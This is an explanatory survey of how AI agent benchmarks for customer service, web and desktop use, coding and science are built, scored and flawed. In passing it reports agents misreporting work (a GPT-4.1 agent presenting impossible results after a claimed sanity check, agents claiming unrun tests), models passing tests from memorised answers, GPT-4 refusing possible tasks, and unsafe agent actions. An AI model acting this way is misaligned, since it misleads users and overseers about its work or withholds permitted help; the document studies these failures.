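| τ²-bench, 2025 | 114 telecom | The customer also has tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 49% |
| τ³-bench banking, 2026 | 97 | Rules and tools hidden in documents | GPT-5.2: 25.5% |
| τ³-bench voice, 2026 | 278 | Noisy phone calls | Voice agents: 26–38% |

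The retail, airline and telecom tests are close to saturation in text. If simulated customers still spoil tasks as often as they did in 2025, even a perfect agent would score only about 90% across the three, and GPT-5 had reached 85%. Agents could still improve a lot on the banking and voice tests in March 2026. The models that set those scores are now several releases old, so the best current agents probably do better.

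### Many applications at once

A customer-service agent has about a dozen tools, all made for its job. An office assistant may have hundreds, most of them irrelevant to the task, and may have to copy information between applications.

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps and has 750 tasks. The agent writes code to operate the apps, and it passes a task only if unit tests show that it made the requested changes and no others.

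*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests agents on real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe tools so that any agent can use them. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of these tools. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools. Every task includes distractors, which are plausible tools that it doesn't need, because earlier work had found that agents often fail to identify the right tool. Comparable benchmarks with hand-made tasks had fewer than 250, so their scores were less precise. For an agent that passes half the tasks, the margin of error is about 6 points with 250 tasks and 3 points with 1,000. However, MCP-Atlas has the same problem as ToolBench, because the contents of real servers can change between tests.

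Toolathlon, short for "Tool Decathlon", has even more tools, with 604 across 32 applications. Its tasks take many steps, and the best model in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) lists errors in tool calls and trouble with long records of earlier steps among the main causes of failure.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software. Its 600 public tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, in 47 simulated applications. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) explain that the agent has to discover which functions each application offers, follow layered business rules and ignore misleading records. The grader looks only at the final data in each application. According to *Occamy-1.0*, it gives no credit for conditions that were already true at the start, so an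 agent can't earn credit by doing nothing. Breaking a business rule also affects the grade. In April 2026 the best models scored below 10%, but models have improved a great deal since, so that result is weak evidence of what they can do now.

### Consistency and safety in everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in November and early December 2026. Its 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or planning a trip, are based on more than ten million requests to personal assistants, grouped by topic. A typical task starts with about 190 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Ten tasks have code tests. For the other 90, an LLM judge marks a total of 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

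The models ran in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort and with three attempts each, which gave 84,600 runs.

| | Single run passes | At least one of three passes | All three pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-4o's were on τ-bench. It passed every attempt on about half of the tasks, failed every attempt on a quarter, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore not fix most of its failures.

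Some of the failures are also less serious than they sound. In one task, the user asks for a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, schedule and diet, along with the exact files that determined the choice. The agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs but passed only 220. In 518 runs, the only fault was an incomplete list of files. The criterion is fair because the user asked for the files, but most people could still have used the recommendation.

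In 17.1% of all runs, the agent failed at least one safety criterion. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 12.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 26% for the weakest models. Even among runs that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed on safety. These rates include omissions as well as active mistakes, so they don't measure how often agents acted dangerously. The safety criterion that agents failed most often, in 76% of runs on that task, required a plan for the day to cover a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. In 40% of runs on a task about freight charges, the agent recommended a duplicate payment or made a similar billing error.

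The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, adds more uncertainty. It was also one of the models under test and finished third. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of a sample of its decisions, but they confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in that sample. They did not check verdicts on whole tasks, where a single wrong decision can turn a pass into a failure. Koc and several coauthors also work on OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, though it ranked in the middle.

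Across all the models tested, the choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of harness. The best and worst models in a single harness were typically 48 points apart, while changing the harness typically moved a model's score by about 8 points. Among the five best models, the two effects were about the same size. Price varied more than pass rate among the top models. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of runs at an estimated $0.19 each, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10.

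*BARC-Bench* (2026) tests safety more directly, with harmless requests that an agent can carry out in a harmful way. Four models attempted every task five times each. All except GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely at least once on most tasks. Their rate of unsafe behavior per attempt could still be fairly low, because an agent that acted unsafely at random in 13% of its attempts would do so at least once in five attempts on half of the tasks. But even that rate would mean an unsafe act about once a week for someone who gives an agent the same kind of errand every day.

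## How are web navigation and computer use tested?

Many websites and desktop programs offer no functions for an agent to call, so the agent has to use them the way a person does, through pages and windows. Benchmarks for this skill differ in what the agent sees and in whether it works on a recording of a site, a working copy or the live site.

### What the agent sees and does

An agent can receive a web page as HTML (the page's source code), as a screenshot, or as an accessibility tree. The tree is a text outline, originally meant for screen readers, that lists each button, link and text field with its label. It is much shorter than the HTML, but it can't show visual details, such as the stripes on a shirt in a photo. A screenshot shows these details but usually covers only the visible part of the page.

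Agents can take roughly the actions a keyboard and mouse allow: click, type, scroll, press a key combination, switch tabs and go back. The difficulty depends heavily on how the agent specifies what to click. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives every element a number, so an agent that reads `[1582] Add to Cart` can reply `click [1582]`, much like picking from a list. An agent that works from pixels has to supply screen coordinates, so it can choose the right button and still miss it. In the experiments in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), clicking by coordinates succeeded far less often than clicking by number.

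Some harnesses also let the agent run code. A single command can rename 200 files, which would otherwise take hundreds of clicks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent both click and run shell commands on a desktop benchmark where most of the official baselines only click and type. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with theirs.

### Recorded pages: Mind2Web

Mind2Web (Deng et al., 2023) contains about 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. People carried out each task while the researchers saved the pages and actions. The grader compares each action the agent predicts with what the person did.

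Testing agents on recordings of people doing web tasks is inexpensive and repeatable, and it covers far more sites than anyone could rebuild. But most web tasks can be done in several ways. If the person filtered shoes by size and then by color, an agent that starts with color is marked wrong. The agent also can't try a link to see where it goes, because the recording contains only the pages the person visited.

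Recordings also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 of the tasks against the current websites and found that 47% no longer worked or had obsolete recorded solutions.

### Working copies: WebShop, WebArena and VisualWebArena

Testers can run a copy of a website on their own computer, where the agent can take any route through the site and they can reset it after each run. WebShop, from 2022, simulates one online store with more than a million products. The agent gets one of about 12,000 shopping requests and buys an item, which the grader compares with the request. Human experts succeeded 59% of the time and the best agent 29%.

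WebArena has four full sites: a shop, a Reddit-like forum, the code-hosting service GitLab, and a store management system. It also has a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, such as "create an account on one site identical to my account on another".

One task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find the forum for New York, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. The grader then checks that the latest post's address contains "/f/nyc" and that its text contains "a car in NYC", regardless of the route the agent took. This test may depend too much on exact wording, since "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail, while "Nobody needs a car in NYC" would pass.

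If the tester hasn't reset the site, an agent that does nothing might pass because a post from an earlier run is still there. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* reports six successes caused by leftover content in its own experiments, but none among the 37 WebArena runs it audited.

Some WebArena tasks require the agent to find a fact, and the grader checks the answer against a reference, either by matching the text or by having a language model compare the two. A few tasks are impossible, such as finding the phone number of a shop that doesn't list one, and the agent should say so. Zhou and colleagues first told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, and it gave up on 55% of the possible tasks. Without this instruction, its overall score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, the best result at launch.

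Five computer science students completed 78% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds on average. About half of their failures were slips, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time. The gap between 14% and 78% was therefore real, but a careful agent could score above 78%.

Agents have improved a lot since then, though the official grader understates some of the progress. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 tasks that three agents had all failed and found that about 134 of them, a fifth of all the tasks considered, had wrong annotations or a faulty check. Xue and colleagues compare human reviewers' verdicts on a sample of WebArena runs with the official grader's. The reviewers passed 55% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs, while the official grader passed 31%. The range of 35–45% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for the best agents is therefore probably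 too low, even for models from early 2025.

Several teams have tried to repair the benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected the labels of 71 tasks by hand, which helps but makes its score hard to compare with others. WebArena-Verified is a shared correction with audited tasks and reference answers, and a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same run, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), people review the runs marked as failures. They overturn a failure only if evidence other than the agent's own claim, such as the state of the site or a screenshot, shows that the agent finished the task. Because they don't review successes, their corrections can only raise a score.

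VisualWebArena adds 910 tasks that depend on images, for example finding a product that matches a photo. At launch, people completed 89% of them and the best agent completed 16%.

### Live sites: WebVoyager, AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web

WebArena's copies of websites have no pop-up ads, no redesigns and no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. Testing on the live web includes all of these, but the correct answer to a task can change from week to week.

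AssistantBench asks only questions with stable answers, which rules out most of what people want a web agent to do, such as checking today's prices or filling in a form. Its 214 tasks require time-consuming searches across several sites, and the grader gives partial credit for words that match the reference answer. The sites can also fail. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 AssistantBench failures and attributed five to broken tasks. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. The wording of the benchmark's instructions also lowered some models' scores.

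WebVoyager became the favorite benchmark of companies that sell web agents, and by early 2025 some reported success rates near 90%. Xue and colleagues found three reasons why these scores were too high.

WebVoyager covers only 15 sites and a narrow range of tasks, many of them written by a language model. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that makes one Google search, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It succeeded on 51 of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so about half the benchmark hardly required navigating a website. The LLM judge was also too generous. It read the agent's closing message along with the screenshots, and it often passed runs in which that message was false.

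Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. They took most of the tasks from Mind2Web or a live version of it and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks. They then tested six web agents, starting each run on the right site and telling the agent not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled any disagreement.

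They also used these human verdicts to validate a new LLM judge, WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses those and the record of the agent's actions, but not the agent's closing message, to decide whether the agent completed the task.

| Agent | Success according to people | According to WebJudge (using o4-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
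| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% |

Three newer agents made no measurable progress over SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. The two leading agents did well on easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, but much worse on longer ones. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range. Operator was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person in its successful runs, and a hard task could last 44 minutes.

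WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 86% of runs, compared with 79% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. Because some of its errors cancelled out, its success rates were off by only 3.8 points on average, but they were too low for every agent and nine points too low for one of the two best. WebJudge is accurate enough to separate Operator from SeeAct, but not to rank agents that are only a few points apart.

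Later in 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran Online-Mind2Web with general-purpose models in two open-source harnesses. GPT-5 in SeeAct scored highest, at 42.3%, and the whole test cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. None of these models reached Operator's 61%, perhaps because OpenAI had built Operator for browsing. Xue and colleagues promise to replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years come from slightly different tests.

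### BrowseComp: persistent search

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tests searching rather than the skill with menus and filters that a shopping task may require. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started from a fact and added clues that each fit many things but together fit only one. In one example, the agent has to name a paper from a particular conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied at Dartmouth as an undergraduate and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. A few searches are enough to verify the title, but to find it, an agent may have to go through thousands of papers and look up their authors.

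As in GAIA, the grader needs only the final answer. A weakness of this method is that the writers could not be sure only one paper fits the clues.

Human testers, who could give up after two hours, answered 29% of the questions, and about one in seven of their answers didn't match the reference answer. GPT-4o with web access scored 1.9% at launch, while OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for long searches, scored 51.5%. According to a table in R&D World (2026), by June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team of agents, and GPT-5.5 had reached 84.4%. So agents now search far more persistently than people do, at least when a question has one definite answer.

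With scores this high, BrowseComp is close to saturation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November 2026 model, reports results on a different search test, WANDR. Under a relaxed scoring rule, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82.1% and its predecessor scored 68.7%, so WANDR still separates models.

### OSWorld: a whole desktop

OSWorld, from 2024, gives the agent a complete virtual computer with a browser, office programs, an image editor and other software. It has 369 tasks, such as updating a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of recent transactions. A script prepares the files and opens the programs, the agent works with mouse and keyboard, and another script checks the final state, such as the contents of the saved spreadsheet. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

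People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best agent at launch completed 12%. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that Simular's Agent S was the first agent to pass the human baseline, with 72.6% in December 2025.

The comparison is less exact than it looks because the test had changed in the meantime. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified after feedback from AI companies and others. According to the research group Epoch AI, the update affected most of the instructions, about 10% of the instructions have changed again since, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live data. The corrected version still has faults. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 runs marked as failures and found that eight had succeeded and two had faced broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine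 that has no battery.

Three Claude models scored between 85.0% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified in R&D World's June table. The benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and because some tasks are faulty, scores may have little room to rise. Epoch AI takes saturating OSWorld to show only that a model can do simple, realistic tasks in common open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document.

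*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these with 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, and looking up employee details in an old report. A new email changes the situation partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by a language model.

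The grader tests the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints, and 88% of the total score comes from program checks rather than an LLM judge. The results include a partial score and full completion, which requires passing every checkpoint.

| Version | Tasks | Best full completion | Best partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, 2024 | 369 | 12% at launch | – |
| OSWorld-Verified, 2025 | Corrected OSWorld tasks | 85.4%, June 2026 | – |
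| OSWorld 2.0, 2026 | 108 | 20.6% at launch | 54.8% at launch |
| OSWorld 2.1, 2026 | Offline set | – | 89.3%, November 2026 |

The launch scores for OSWorld 2.0 came from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 completed about 13% of the tasks while generating less than a fifth as much text. The agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Clicking and coding were rarely the problem. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

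Scores then rose quickly, but they are easy to misread. The 73% "success rate" that Cross reported for Simular's agent Sai in August 2026 is more likely a partial score than the share of tasks Sai could handle without help, which is how Cross interpreted it. On the slightly newer OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic gives later models partial scores of 89.3% (Claude Fable 5.2), 81.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) and 79.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Full completion rates are probably well below these scores.

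## How is coding tested?

HumanEval, a 2021 test, consists of short programming problems that each require writing one function. Programmers spend much of their time changing existing software, where a fix has to work with thousands of other lines of code. In most newer coding benchmarks, the agent therefore has to change code in a repository, a project's complete collection of code.

### SWE-bench: repairing real software

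SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Contributors propose changes in pull requests, which the project's maintainers can merge into the official code. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of lines to add and remove.

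OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark grades an agent's patch. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the issue. Others already pass and should keep passing, which shows that the patch hasn't broken something else. The agent sees none of these tests, and it solves the task only if all of them pass.

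One task, django-11451, comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue asks that Django's login function stop querying the database when the username is missing. The programmer who fixed it added two lines:

```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The `return` ends the function before it reaches the database. The table shows how two simplified tests would grade this patch and a careless one that ends the function every time.

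| Test | Old code | Correct patch | Careless patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in without a username and count the database queries (should be none) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Log in with a valid username and password | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Verdict | | Solved | Not solved |

The careless patch does what the issue asks, but now nobody can log in. Without the second test, it would count as a solution.

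### SWE-bench Verified: how the standard lost its value

The original SWE-bench contained many unfair tasks. Some issues were too vague, some tests accepted only one of several correct fixes, and some tests failed because of how the computer was set up. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three independent reviewers for each, and kept 500. Yehudai and colleagues call the resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, the de facto benchmark for software engineering agents.

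By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models caused the remaining failures, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported.

| Finding | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% |
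| Tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the most common fault. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that adds the feature without using that name fails, because the test file crashes before it checks anything. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent is given only one of them.

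OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so a top score of 80.9% left little room for fair improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. To test this, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the text of the issue and the patch with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line Django fix from a fragment of the issue. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, OpenAI used a separate judge model to check for leaks.

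Memory can help an agent pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. The audit doesn't include an estimate of how much memory raised the models' scores. Still, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

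### SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. According to Yehudai and colleagues, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, many of which take hours and require changes to several files. It is graded the same way as SWE-bench. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Then OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. If that is right, an agent that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the top score of 80.3% must include some passes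 on broken tasks.

Both benchmarks turn old pull requests into tasks automatically, and OpenAI blames many of the faults on this. Contributors and maintainers often discuss a change at length, so the issue alone may not include what they agreed on. The tests in a pull request check one particular change, and their author had no reason to allow for other solutions.

SWE-Lancer (Miserendino and colleagues, 2025) uses about 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork that paid over $1 million in total. Each task is worth what the client paid, so a $5,000 feature counts as much as twenty $250 bug fixes. La, Jo and colleagues (2026) note in *GameEngineBench* that the tests for the programming tasks operate the finished application through a browser. These tests don't depend on what the agent calls its functions, so they should avoid the pylint problem. In the management tasks, the agent chooses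 among several proposals for a job, and the grader compares its choice with the human manager's. This tests judgment that SWE-bench doesn't test, although the agent may match the manager's choice by guessing, or the manager may have chosen badly.

### Terminal-Bench: anything a command line can do

In Terminal-Bench, agents type commands to complete tasks that go beyond fixing repositories. Each task has a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer with the necessary files), a solution that a person has checked, and tests that examine the container after the agent finishes. The 80 tasks in the first release included configuring networks, analyzing data and building the Linux operating system from its source code.

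In one of the original tasks, the agent must find two peaks in a Raman spectrum, which shows how a material scatters light. The file lists wavelengths, but scientists usually use a different unit. An agent based on GPT-4.1 looked for the peaks where they would be in the usual unit. It got impossible results, such as negative peak heights, and reported them after what it called a sanity check. Tests on the final numbers catch this error whatever the agent says about its work.

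Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page lists the later versions.

| Version | Tasks | Main change | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2025 | 80 at launch | | |
| 2.0, November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more thoroughly checked | Under 65% in the launch paper |
| 2.1, May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | 92.8%, September 2026 |
| 3.0, July 2026 | 74 | New tasks in seven domains | 34.4% at launch |
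| 4.0, August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 repaired | 57.9%, September 2026 |

In Terminal-Bench 3.0, a task's output can be a program, a musical score, a computer-aided design or a formal proof. Agents have internet access but are told not to look for solutions, an approach Terminal-Bench calls "surprisingly effective". The tests run in a separate container from the agent, so the agent can't tamper with them.

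Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, because some runs had failed only for lack of time. It also dropped eight tasks. Two had become too easy, two had solutions on the internet, two led models to refuse, and two had technical or quality problems. The benchmark is now maintained like software, and its version number shows whether old results still count. A change in the first digit means testers have to run the agents again, a change in the second requires only regrading the stored runs, and a change in the third leaves the scores valid.

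The difference between scores on versions 2.1 and 4.0 shows how much saturation can hide. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports scores on both versions for the company's own model, SWE-2, and for competing models. Cognition also makes the coding agent Devin.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
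| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

The six models score within five points of each other on version 2.1, with SWE-2 in the lead. On version 4.0, GPT-6 Astra completes more than twice as many tasks as SWE-2. A buyer who had seen only the older scores would have thought the models were about equally capable.

### What passing the tests leaves out

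When OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Pro, they most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. *GameEngineBench* shows how easily this can happen. Its 110 tasks ask agents to add features to video games, many of which several players can join over a network. If one player is hit, the game has to reduce that player's health on the server and also show the change on everyone else's computer. In 53 tasks, the grader checks another player's copy of the game as well as the server's. About one in nine submissions for those tasks (64 in total) passed every check on a single copy but failed on another player's.

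Code can also behave correctly but be unwelcome because it duplicates a function the project already has, ignores the project's conventions, or changes files unrelated to the issue. The most direct evidence that this matters comes from experiments by METR. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), these experiments show that models with high scores on SWE-bench-style tests often write patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. But a rejected patch isn't necessarily useless. Maintainers also send back work by people, who then revise it, while most benchmarks grade only the first submission.

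### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode tries to build the maintainer's decision into the grader. Cognition recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks for the projects they maintain, and they spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants by reading the code.

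The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blocking, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Ordinary tests check behavior. When a correct solution merely uses different names than the tests expect, a language model adapts the tests, which addresses the pylint problem. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and how much. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the fault. An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability.

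One task is to write a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program to standard error. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to save warnings in a file, only the first line of these warnings will be saved. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scores zero. A human reviewer would probably have asked for a small correction instead.

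Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduces larger tasks from more repositories, with more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the user reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

Artificial Analysis runs each of the 132 tasks three times. A run that fails any blocking check scores zero, and any other run gets a weighted share of the rubric's points. For example, an agent that passes every blocking check in 60% of its runs and earns 80% of the points in each of those runs scores 48%. The score therefore can't exceed the share of mergeable changes.

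At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so by the benchmark's standard this agent produces a mergeable change about half the time. That standard may be stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project actually merged, often because the reviewers found an edge case the original had missed.

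Cognition, which sells coding agents, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check whether the criteria are fair. However, the results don't favor Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which scored 50.0% on the previous version and 23.9% on this one, behind five competitors.

### sudo L7: grading the engineer's judgment

FrontierCode grades the patch, but an agent can write good code and still claim to have run tests it never ran. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) grades the whole run, including the agent's commands and final report. The name refers to level 7 (staff engineer), a senior rank at technology companies. Senior engineers wrote the benchmark's 60 tasks, 38 of which use private production code.

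The requests are as vague as real ones, such as "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?" Ten tasks rest on a false premise, which the agent should point out. In some cases, the right response is a plan or a warning rather than code. Heiner and colleagues give examples of working software that should not be released, such as a password manager that displays saved passwords in plain text and a stock dashboard that shows simulated prices without labeling them as simulated.

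Each task has a hidden rubric with a median of 22 criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories, which together contain about six criteria per task. More than half of these criteria concern something other than whether the code works. For instance, 66 of them test whether the agent truthfully reports what it did.

The November leaderboard covers 19 models, and several of them also have FrontierCode 2.0 scores.

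| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | sudo L7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 31.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 16.1% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 16.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 12.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are less than three points apart on FrontierCode but 15 points apart on sudo L7. One possible explanation is that GPT-6 Astra writes code of similar quality but is worse at raising risks or reporting on its work. The leaderboard gives only one pass rate per model, which isn't enough to confirm this, and the two benchmarks also use different tasks and harnesses.

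Every task was built around a point where a leading model had failed, so the pass rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail at ordinary engineering work. The grading is also partly subjective. Heiner and colleagues compared three language models with human engineers and found that each model agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of the criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. The benchmark's grader, GPT-6 Sol, was not one of the three, though it was rated about as highly as the leading alternatives in an internal comparison. When a single criterion can fail an attempt, two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether the attempt passed.

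## How is scientific research tested?

Writing a grader is much harder for research than for coding, because nobody knows the answer to a research question in advance. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by reusing finished studies. The agent writes one of a study's programs, repeats its experiments, or tries to beat its result. A few tests from 2026 go further and measure whether agents can choose good experiments or answer an open question.

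### Writing scientific code

SciCode (Tian et al., 2024) consists of programs that scientists needed for their own work in fields such as physics, chemistry and biology. The scientists split each program into about four functions. In a simulation of a gas, for example, one function might calculate the forces between particles, another might move the particles, and a third might compute the temperature. The model writes the functions in order, and numerical tests compare their output with known values. To solve a problem, the model has to get every function right.

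SciCode scores are easy to misread because some count whole problems and others count functions. The best model at launch solved 4.6% of the problems. Artificial Analysis gives models background notes and reports the share of functions they get right, which was a little over half for the best models by late 2025. A model that got each function right 55% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 9% of four-function problems.

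ScienceAgentBench, from a team led by researchers at Ohio State University, requires the agent to write a complete program. Its tasks come from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology. The agent gets a dataset and a short instruction, for example to train a model that predicts whether a chemical is toxic. The grader runs the program and checks the result against a criterion written for that task, such as a minimum accuracy. If the output is a chart, an LLM judge compares it with a reference chart.

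### Repeating a published study

In CORE-Bench (Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the agent gets the code and data behind a published paper, runs the code, and answers questions about the results. At the hardest level, it also has to work out which software to install. Some results vary slightly each time the code runs, so the grader accepts any number within a range based on three manual runs.

This benchmark is saturated. *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of research benchmarks, lists scores of 21.5% for an agent based on GPT-4o in September 2024 and 95.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Better models account for only part of this gain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the harness that the Princeton team had built for the benchmark and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Correcting the grader's mistakes by hand raised the score from 78% to 95.5%. Even a perfect score would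 show only that the agent can rerun a study, since the grader doesn't test whether the study's conclusions are right.

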